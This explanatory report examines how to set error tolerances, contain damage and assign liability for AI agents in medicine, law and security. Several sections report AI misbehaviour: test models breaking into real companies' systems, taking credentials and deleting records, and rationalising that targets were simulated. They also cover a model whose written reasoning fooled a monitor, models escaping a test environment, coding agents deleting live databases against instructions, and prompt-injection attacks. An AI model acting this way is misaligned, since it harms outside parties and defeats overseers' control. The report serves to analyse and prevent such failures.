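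Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a very simple task, in which models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of them made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy fell over time even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong ones. Models that reason before they answer were not affected by the planted errors, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

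The 82 percent figure is therefore too high for an agent that becomes less accurate as a task goes on, and too low for one that corrects its mistakes or whose failures occur mostly in a few difficult tasks.

Independence matters most when one agent checks another. If each misses 10 percent of errors, together they miss only 1 percent when their misses are unrelated, but could miss the full 10 percent when they have the same blind spots. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against simply multiplying their reliabilities. Using different models should help. In tests of medical advice, Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work.

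### Ten attacks among 10,000 alerts

Suppose a company's security tools raise 10,000 alerts a day, and ten of them come from real attacks, one alert per attack. An agent sorts the alerts with 99 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, so it flags 99 percent of the real attacks and 1 percent of the 9,990 harmless alerts. Analysts receive about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones a day. The agent also misses an attack every ten days on average, or about 36 a year.

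Any one of the thirty-six attacks the agent misses may be enough to ruin the company. The agent would still be a large improvement if the company's analysts have time to read only 3,000 of the alerts, chosen at random, because they would miss seven attacks a day, or more than 2,500 a year, even if they never misjudged an alert. It would be a poor substitute for a team that could read every alert carefully.

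Attackers can also make the misses correlated. An intruder who finds a technique the agent overlooks will use it again, so the year's 36 misses might all come in the same week. But many attacks set off several alerts, so an agent that misses the first may catch the next, unless it misses them all for the same reason.

### How many documents a search may miss

In a US civil lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. A large company may have millions of emails, so its lawyers often use software that learns from their decisions on some documents and predicts which others are relevant. Recall, the same measure as sensitivity, is the share of relevant documents that a search finds. Precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant.

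In *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (2020), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas considered how much recall is enough. Spirit's retired chief executive was suing the company in a dispute worth about $50 million. Spirit searched 322,000 documents and stopped when it reached 85 percent recall. Its reviewers had already marked about 800 more documents as relevant, and the former executive wanted those too.

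The judge refused to order Spirit to produce them. Spirit had already spent about $600,000 on the search, and a final check of the remaining documents would have cost another $30,000 to $40,000, which the former executive was unwilling to pay. The judge had found no case in which a court required 100 percent recall, and cited guidance that 75 to 85 percent is appropriate in many cases.

Nobody has read the documents that the software rejected, so lawyers use an elusion test to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. Reviewers read a random sample of the rejected documents and count the relevant ones. Suppose the software selects 10,000 of 100,000 documents, and 8,000 of those are relevant. Reviewers then read 1,500 of the 90,000 rejected documents and find 25 relevant ones. That rate, 1.7 percent, suggests that the software missed about 1,500 relevant documents in all. The estimated recall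 is 8,000 out of 9,500, or 84 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be between 78 and 89 percent.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that reviewers must sample the rejected documents to put a useful limit on how many relevant ones the software missed, no matter how many of the selected documents they read. They also show why a low rate of misses can be misleading. If only 1 percent of a collection is relevant, a search whose misses amount to 0.5 percent of the collection has missed half of the relevant documents.

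Lawyers argue about such details because they affect the cost. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit, the two sides disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion and how precise the sample should be, according to the law firm Sidley. The plaintiffs wanted 98 percent confidence with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, and OpenAI proposed 95 percent with a margin of 5. By the standard formula, reviewers would have to read about 3,400 documents under the plaintiffs' proposal and about 385 under OpenAI's.

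Recall also depends on who decides what is relevant. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that a generative AI tool had achieved 88 percent recall on documents from the opioid litigation, compared with 64 percent for an older machine-learning process. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found the comparison unfair, because junior lawyers could reject documents that the older software had selected, but nobody filtered the generative tool's selections. When junior lawyers made the final decision in both processes, recall was 64 percent for the older process and 59.5 percent for the generative tool. Without their decisions, recall was 97 percent for the older software and 88 percent for the generative tool, although the older software achieved this by selecting about three-quarters of the collection.

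All of these figures depend on treating one expert's judgement as correct, so a recall of 88 percent here means 88 percent agreement with that expert about 73 documents. The junior lawyers rejected 34 percent of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61 percent of those the junior lawyers considered relevant. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in the comparison because they developed a competing search method that did well in it, but the reviewers' disagreement doesn't depend on that method.

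Federal courts still haven't set a general standard for recall, according to Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*. For example, a 2024 order in litigation against Uber required the company to disclose its recall but did not specify a percentage.

Courts are right to treat missed documents and invented cases differently. A lawyer can check thirty citations in a few hours, whereas finding the last relevant email among 322,000 documents could cost more than the email is worth. A missing document often repeats what others already show, while an invented case misleads the court about the law. But recall counts every document equally, so a search with 85 percent recall could still miss the one email that would have decided the case. The judge in *Lawson* addressed this by noting that the former executive's claims didn't depend on a "smoking gun".

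### The dispute over comparators

Bauer (2018) explains in the *Richmond Journal of Law & Technology* that courts used to assume human document review was accurate, and began to ask for statistics mainly when software arrived. The judge in *Lawson* quoted an earlier ruling that courts should not hold the software to a higher standard than manual review. Many supporters of medical AI make a similar argument.

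*Clinical AI* (2026) is the fullest recent statement of the case for judging AI agents against current care. It summarises a workshop held in November 2025 by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US non-profit that evaluates health technology. Participants felt strongly that evaluators should compare autonomous AI with the care that patients in a particular place receive today, not with ideal care. Only about half of US patients receive the care that guidelines recommend, and only one in four people with high blood pressure has it under control. If regulators demand near-perfection from an agent, they may leave the other three-quarters with care that isn't controlling their blood pressure.

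The blog post *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* (2026) points out that people still go to doctors even though estimates put diagnostic error at 10 to 15 percent. Wu and colleagues also ask what the models should be compared with, because in their test doing nothing risked severe harm more often than following any model's advice.

This argument warrants caution because PHTI's report records opinions from a workshop whose participants included technology developers and investors, who would benefit from a lower standard. The participants also disagreed about how much evidence to require. PHTI expects well-resourced hospitals to ask for proof that an agent is no worse than existing care, while hospitals with fewer alternatives may accept less. The report also cites a 2025 article by Khozin, Elemento and Sternberg that calls for randomised trials of medical AI. STAT's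 *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* agrees that patients' access to care is terrible but argues for much more safety research.

The choice of comparator can reverse the verdict on an agent. Suppose an agent that renews prescriptions causes serious harm in 15 of every 1,000 cases. The figures in this table are invented:

| Comparator | Serious harm per 1,000 cases | Verdict on the agent |
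|---|---|---|
| The best expert, with the full medical record | 5 | Three times as harmful |
| A median practitioner | 20 | Slightly safer |
| No renewal, because the patient can't get an appointment | 60 | Much safer |

The best expert's error rate is a useful target for developers because it shows how much harm is avoidable. But requiring an agent to match it before release would deny the agent to patients who have no chance of seeing such an expert. The median practitioner is a fairer standard for an agent that would replace ordinary doctors. Even with the same average error rate as that practitioner, though, a widely used agent can still carry a greater risk of injuring many people in the same way at once, because it repeats its mistakes everywhere.

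When deciding whether to offer people an agent, the right comparison is with the care they actually get, which differs from person to person. The agent in the table would help a patient with no doctor and harm one whose own doctor is unusually careful. A service open to everybody will attract both, so its evaluators need to find out what its users would otherwise have done. Doing nothing is the realistic alternative for many people with an unmet legal need, but it was not in the cases that Wu and colleagues used, where a primary care doctor had already asked a specialist for advice.

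If an agent in a poor district only has to be better than no care, its owner has little reason to improve it, and the health system has less reason to send a doctor. PHTI partly addresses this by proposing minimum safety standards that could become stricter if adverse events increase. Regulators could also raise the comparator as other services, including other agents, improve.

All of this requires somebody to measure the comparator as carefully as the agent, which Utah's pilot does not do.

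### What an average hides

Suppose an agent makes serious errors in 1 percent of renewals overall. Among the 95 percent of patients with healthy kidneys the rate is 0.5 percent, and among the 5 percent with kidney disease it is 10.5 percent. The average is accurate, but a patient with kidney disease who relied on it would underestimate the risk by a factor of about ten. A larger test doesn't necessarily reveal this. A random sample of 1,000 patients would include only about 50 with kidney disease, and even if the agent made no errors among those 50, the true error rate for patients with kidney disease could be as high as 6 percent. Testers therefore have to recruit enough people from each group at higher risk and report each group's results separately.

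Averages can hide rare disasters in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1 percent could still score well on average. They report safety separately and treat any decline as crossing a hard limit.

One response is to give severe errors more weight, but the result then depends on the weights. Rabanser and colleagues count a high-severity violation as four times as bad as a low-severity one. In Wu and colleagues' medical test, a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one. Consider two agents that each handle 1,000 cases:

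| Agent | Errors | Score if severe counts 4 times as much as mild | Score if severe counts 24 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 mild | 20 | 20 |
| B | 3 severe | 12 | 72 |

A lower score is better, so agent B does better than agent A with the first set of weights and much worse with the second. Most patients would surely prefer agent A if "severe" includes death and "mild" means a few days of nausea. The weights are a judgement about how much people mind different harms, and a company should have to publish them before it knows its scores.

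The severity ratings also depend partly on judgement. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three raters agreed, and otherwise moved it down a level. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used similar categories from the World Health Organization but chose the more severe rating when two clinicians disagreed. The same disagreement would therefore make an agent look safer in the first study than in the second.

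Evaluators also have to decide how to treat an agent that does too little. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions separately from harmful advice, and gives the worst omission score to a model that completely refuses to help. It then multiplies the omission score by an urgency weight, from 1.0 where caution is the right answer to 4.0 for emergencies. Penalizing omissions is sensible because an agent could otherwise get a perfect safety record by refusing everyone.

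### What a tolerance has to specify

A statement such as "the agent is 99 percent accurate" doesn't give a regulator or buyer enough to decide anything. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is meaningful only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions and comes with documented evidence. The examples in this section suggest adding a comparator, a unit of measurement and separate limits for severe errors and for groups at special risk. The limits below are only illustrations:

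| | Renewing blood thinners | Citations in a brief | Isolating laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A renewal that could cause severe harm, judged from the full record | A case, quotation or holding that doesn't exist | Cutting off a clean laptop, or leaving an intruder alone |
| Limit | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals | None left in the brief when the lawyer files it | At most 20 clean laptops a week; at least 95% of staged attacks caught |
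| Comparator | The care these patients would otherwise get | A lawyer who opens every case | The same analysts without the agent |
| Separate check | Patients with kidney disease | Quotations and holdings from real cases | Staff who work unusual hours |
| Evidence | Independent review of a random sample | A check of every citation | Review of every isolation, plus regular staged attacks |

The limit on invented citations applies to the work that the lawyer and the agent produce together. A firm can use an agent that invents one citation in a hundred if a lawyer reliably removes the invented ones, though the checking may take more time than the agent saves.

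An agent that passes a difficult case to a person hasn't made an error, and Pan and colleagues would count that as reliable behaviour. But a tolerance should also limit unnecessary referrals, or a company could meet it by referring nearly every case. The tolerance should also apply to a stated version of the agent.

Collecting the evidence can take a long time. To show with 95 percent confidence that severe errors affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 blood thinner renewals, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 renewals and find no severe errors. That is more than five times as many renewals as Doctronic's agent had completed for all drugs by September. One severe error among the 3,000 wouldn't prove that the agent exceeds the limit, but the test would have failed to show that it stays below it. A test planned from the start to allow one severe error would need about 4,700 renewals.

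## Whether damage can be contained, undone and paid for

A limit of one severe error in 1,000 doesn't account for how much damage each error does, which depends on how soon harm follows, whether anyone can undo it and how many people it reaches. An analyst can reconnect a laptop that an agent isolated by mistake, but nobody can take back a client's secret once a stranger has learned it, or reverse a bleed in the brain.

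| Mistaken act | How soon harm follows | Can anyone undo it? | People affected by one act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a clean laptop | At once | Yes, within minutes | One employee |
| Deleting a company's database | At once | Only from a separate backup | Every customer who relies on it |
| Sending confidential files to the wrong person | At once, though nobody may notice | No | The client and anyone the files name |
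| Filing a brief with an invented case | Days or weeks | Usually, if the lawyer corrects it before the judge rules | The client, the opponent and the court |
| Missing a court deadline | The same day | Sometimes, with the court's permission | The client |
| Renewing a blood thinner for a patient with an ulcer | Days to months | The prescription, until the patient takes the drug; a bleed, no | One patient |

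Some actions can be reversed for a while, which gives a service time to have them checked. A pharmacy can cancel a wrong prescription renewal until the patient collects it, so a service could hold renewals of blood thinners for a day while a doctor reviews them. The delay does little harm if the patient has a week of tablets left, but could be dangerous if she has run out.

Confidential information has to be protected before it is disclosed. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) describe a bug that led Microsoft's Copilot to summarise confidential emails for weeks, despite labels that should have prevented it. Microsoft could correct the code, but that does not take back a summary that has already reached the wrong reader.

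### One faulty update, everywhere at once

The last column of the table shows how many people one act affects, but a widely used agent can repeat that act in many places. The best-known recent example of one error repeated across many computers is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve an AI agent. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty configuration update to its Falcon software, which has deep access to customers' computers so that it can detect intruders. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

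CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many computers could no longer start properly, so they couldn't download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. Rollback works only if the damaged system can still receive it. A bug in CrowdStrike's automated check had let the faulty file through, and the company had sent the file to all its customers without trying it on a small group first.

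Suppose an update causes a renewal agent to make unsafe renewals in 2 percent of cases, and the agent handles 10,000 renewals a day. If the company takes three days to notice, the agent makes 600 unsafe renewals. If the company first releases the update to 5 percent of clinics, the agent makes only ten a day. The company may take longer to notice so few errors, but even if it takes six days, the agent makes 60 unsafe renewals instead of 600.

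### Models that left their tests

A fault at one shared supplier also led to most of the intrusions that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. The supplier, Irregular, tests models' hacking skills, and it ran exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers. The test machines should have been offline but had internet access, and models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems.

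Anthropic published the fullest account in September, covering four incidents. In all four, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access and didn't specify which systems it could attack. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

| Model | Harm to outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
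|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials and user data from one company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that its surroundings were simulated |
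| An internal research model | Broke into a company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At that point, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was simulated.

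By September it had changed its view, and it now describes two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also concedes that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the original test, but it continued the attack in most reruns.

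Anthropic found no sign that the models hid what they did or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It was judging its own products, so an outside assessment would be more convincing, and it has given the independent evaluator METR access to investigate. But Anthropic's revised account is harsher than its first, which makes it more credible.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also took such actions only after correctly stating that the situation was fake.

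Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, during an exercise in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company. It reportedly stopped once it recognised that the companies were real (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*) and took no information from them (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). In the statement Sabin quotes, Google discusses contacting the companies and changing the tests, but doesn't judge the model's behaviour. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticises Google for keeping quiet for months, though Irregular says it notified the developers only in late July.

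Meta's model exploited a weakness in another company's service and reportedly altered that company's internal systems (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta blamed the same misconfiguration. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta had promised a full retrospective.

OpenAI's case in July was more serious in one respect, because its models broke out of a test environment whose only link to the outside was restricted. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that link and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took about 17,000 actions in under two days, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026).

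### What test environments need

Even a rare fault matters when companies run many tests. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs. If one run in 10,000 had an open internet connection by accident, about 14 runs would be affected. In practice such faults come in clusters, because one wrong setting can affect every run that uses it, so someone has to check the setting each time.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices it now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

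- Keep the test offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents look elsewhere when it doesn't.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if the machine turns out to be online, while "You do not have internet access" becomes a false statement.
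- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside the limits.

The monitor needs evidence other than the agent's own explanation. In an Anthropic test on the Mythos 5 transcript, one of the company's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning presented everything as a simulation. When the monitor was not given that reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent.

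These practices also make sense outside security research. A hospital that tests a prescription-renewal agent on copied records should make sure the test system can't send orders to a real pharmacy. A law firm should check that a practice brief can't reach a court's filing system. Test designers could also stop giving fictional targets the names of real companies.

### Agents with permission to delete

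Agents have also caused damage in ordinary work, using access their owners gave them. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the backups disappeared too and the outage lasted 30 hours.

The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test area when it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. A standing instruction prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). But the agent's credentials also worked on the live system, and the cloud provider, Railway, kept the backups on the same volume as the data.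 Railway also didn't require confirmation before deletion, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway later recovered the data.

Least privilege would have prevented this loss however badly the agent behaved, and a separate backup would have made it much less serious. The written instruction neither prevented nor reduced the loss, because nothing enforced it.

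In December 2025 Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption after its Kiro coding agent deleted and recreated part of a system. According to The Standard, Amazon blamed "user error", meaning misconfigured access controls, and not AI. Gizmodo reports that Kiro normally needs two people's approval, but the engineer it was working with had broader permissions. Amazon is right that tighter controls would have prevented the interruption, but the agent still chose a drastic fix, so the access controls and the agent's decision may both have been causes.

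Even an agent that only gives advice can contribute to an outage. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links trouble on Amazon's retail site in March to "inaccurate advice" that an agent had taken from an old internal wiki. Amazon responded with more human review.

### Hidden instructions in medical and legal files

An attacker could use prompt injection to turn any of these permissions against their owner. A simulation study published in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025 found that planted text led language models to recommend unsafe treatment in most test conversations, which shows that medical knowledge alone gives little protection. The study tested general chat models in invented consultations, so it didn't measure how often a finished medical product would fail.

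Public tests of legal products are rarer. In December 2025 the security firm PromptArmor reported that hidden text in an uploaded document could make Vincent AI, the product in the trial with law students, show its user a false login screen. Its maker, vLex, fixed the fault. In law, the opposing side supplies many of the documents an agent reads, and some opponents have a motive to tamper with them.

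Makers usually reply that they have fixed the reported fault. For example, SecurityWeek reports that Google confirmed a finding about one of its workplace AI products and said it had mitigated the problem. SecurityWeek also mentions findings that Anthropic and OpenAI had left unpatched. A fix for one attack is useful, but it doesn't show that the product will resist an attack worded differently.

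Utah's AI office responded differently about Doctronic, saying that the vulnerabilities posed little danger to ordinary users. That is reasonable when only the patient using the agent can trick it, but not when the agent also reads referral letters or emails. An outsider could then use those messages to trick the agent and harm a patient who had done nothing unusual.

### When a professional relied on the agent

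Suppose an agent recommends renewing a blood thinner, a doctor approves it without asking about the patient's ulcer, and the patient bleeds. In a US malpractice suit, the patient must prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard, and so caused the injury. The agent's advice is not a defence in itself. The doctor could argue that a careful colleague would also have relied on it, but the patient's lawyer would reply that the accepted standard included asking about ulcers.

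A client who sues a lawyer for citing invented cases usually has to prove that the original lawsuit would have gone better with competent work. This amounts to trying that lawsuit again within the malpractice case. If a court orders the lawyer to pay sanctions, the money generally goes to the court or the other side, not the client.

Neither claim fits well when no professional reviewed the act. The injured person then has to sue the company that built or ran the agent, most likely for negligence. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that such plaintiffs would have to show that the company failed to guard against foreseeable harm. It adds that repeated incidents make harm easier to foresee. After the first two disclosures in July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Meta and Google have since reported similar incidents, so a company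 that now tests a hacking agent without checking its internet connection would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Defective products

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. A new EU directive explicitly extends it to software, including AI, for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

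A patient would normally find it very hard to prove a defect in a language model, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer remains responsible for faults in later updates under its control, and it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

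The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim, so a patient injured by a faulty renewal agent could claim, but a hospital that lost money because a security agent shut down its servers could not. A client who lost a lawsuit and suffered only a financial loss could not claim either. Manufacturers may also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries can restrict this defence.

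In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI.

FDA approval can also affect who pays. Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the manufacturer of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest review is protected from most state-law claims about the device's design. Clearance through the 510(k) route, which UpDoc used, generally gives no such protection. If agents eventually pass the strictest review, patients will have better evidence that the agents work but will be less likely to get compensation when one fails.

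### Disclaimers and insurance

Many software contracts limit what the vendor must pay. ImmuniWeb, which sells security testing, quotes a warning that a company using someone else's AI model would be "fully liable" for the damage and would be unlikely to recover its loss from the vendor. The warning may be too strong as a general rule, but a small firm rarely has the bargaining power to remove a clause that limits the vendor's liability. Doctronic tried to use its terms to limit what patients could recover in the same way.

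A disclaimer binds only people who agreed to it. The companies that Claude and Gemini broke into had no contract covering those tests, so the usual liability limits wouldn't apply to them. Delta Air Lines, which did have a contract with CrowdStrike, sued it for about $500 million after the 2024 failure. CrowdStrike argued that the contract limited its liability to a small fraction of that. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of Delta's suit proceed, including a claim of gross negligence.

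Insurance can pay for damage that a small company can't afford, but some insurers are withdrawing cover for this risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A clinic might therefore buy an agent without realising that its renewed policy no longer covers the agent's mistakes. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Since 2025, some Lloyd's of London insurers have offered cover through the company Armilla for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. These policies depend on someone testing the product, and they give its maker a financial reason to improve it.

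Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one fault can affect all their customers at once. Suppose 10,000 clinics each have a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year, costing $100 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If all the clinics use the same agent and a fault affects every one of them once a century, the average annual cost is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the fault occurs. That may bankrupt the insurer, and patients would then not receive their compensation.

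### When an agent enters someone else's computer

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and allows victims to sue. A person who knowingly did what the models did would be committing a crime (Alston & Bird, 2026), but the law is harder to apply when an agent did it. Just Security explains that most ordinary criminal laws require the accused to have known the facts that made the conduct criminal. But Anthropic's staff apparently believed that their models were offline.

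Cohen and colleagues see a possible way around this in a provision on reckless damage. They argue that a company takes a known risk if it removes a hacking model's safeguards and leaves it connected to the outside. But the provision covers reckless damage only if the accused entered the computer intentionally. They also cite the 1991 appeal in *United States v. Morris*, which upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread without further direction from him. That precedent helps prosecutors only partly, because Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas the testers meant to contain their models.

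Prosecutors nevertheless have a reason to look for suitable cases. An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement against people who use AI to enter computers illegally. Reuters reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general has asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on a more ordinary kind of agent, Perplexity's shopping assistant, which browsed Amazon through customers' accounts. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon block it (Ropes & Gray (2026)). The court held that Amazon would probably lose its hacking claims, because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", with the agent's help.

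Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes two limits of the ruling. The court relied on the assistant's traffic passing through the customer's own computer, and suggested that the result might differ for an agent that was more autonomous or contacted the website's servers directly. The court also left open claims under contract and other law. The ruling therefore gives little reassurance to a company whose model attacks strangers during a test, since no customer asked for the attack.

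### What courts have not decided

Cohen and colleagues report that no court has yet ruled on whose intent counts when an autonomous agent breaks into a computer without being told to. A judge could look at the person who wrote the prompt, the manager who removed the safeguards, or the company as a whole, and might find that none of them had the necessary intent.

The law also has no settled rule on when a doctor may reasonably rely on an agent that has performed well in trials. If courts always blame the doctor, hospitals will have a reason to keep a clinician in every case, even one who has no time to check the agent's work. If courts excuse the doctor too readily, the patient will have to claim against the maker, which may have disclaimed liability or be unable to pay. As agents improve, a patient may also argue that a doctor was negligent for not using one.

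Courts will also have to divide losses among several companies. In the PocketOS case, these could have included the startup that gave the agent access, the makers of Cursor and Claude, and the cloud provider that stored the backups with the data. Each could plausibly have argued that a precaution by another company would have prevented the loss.
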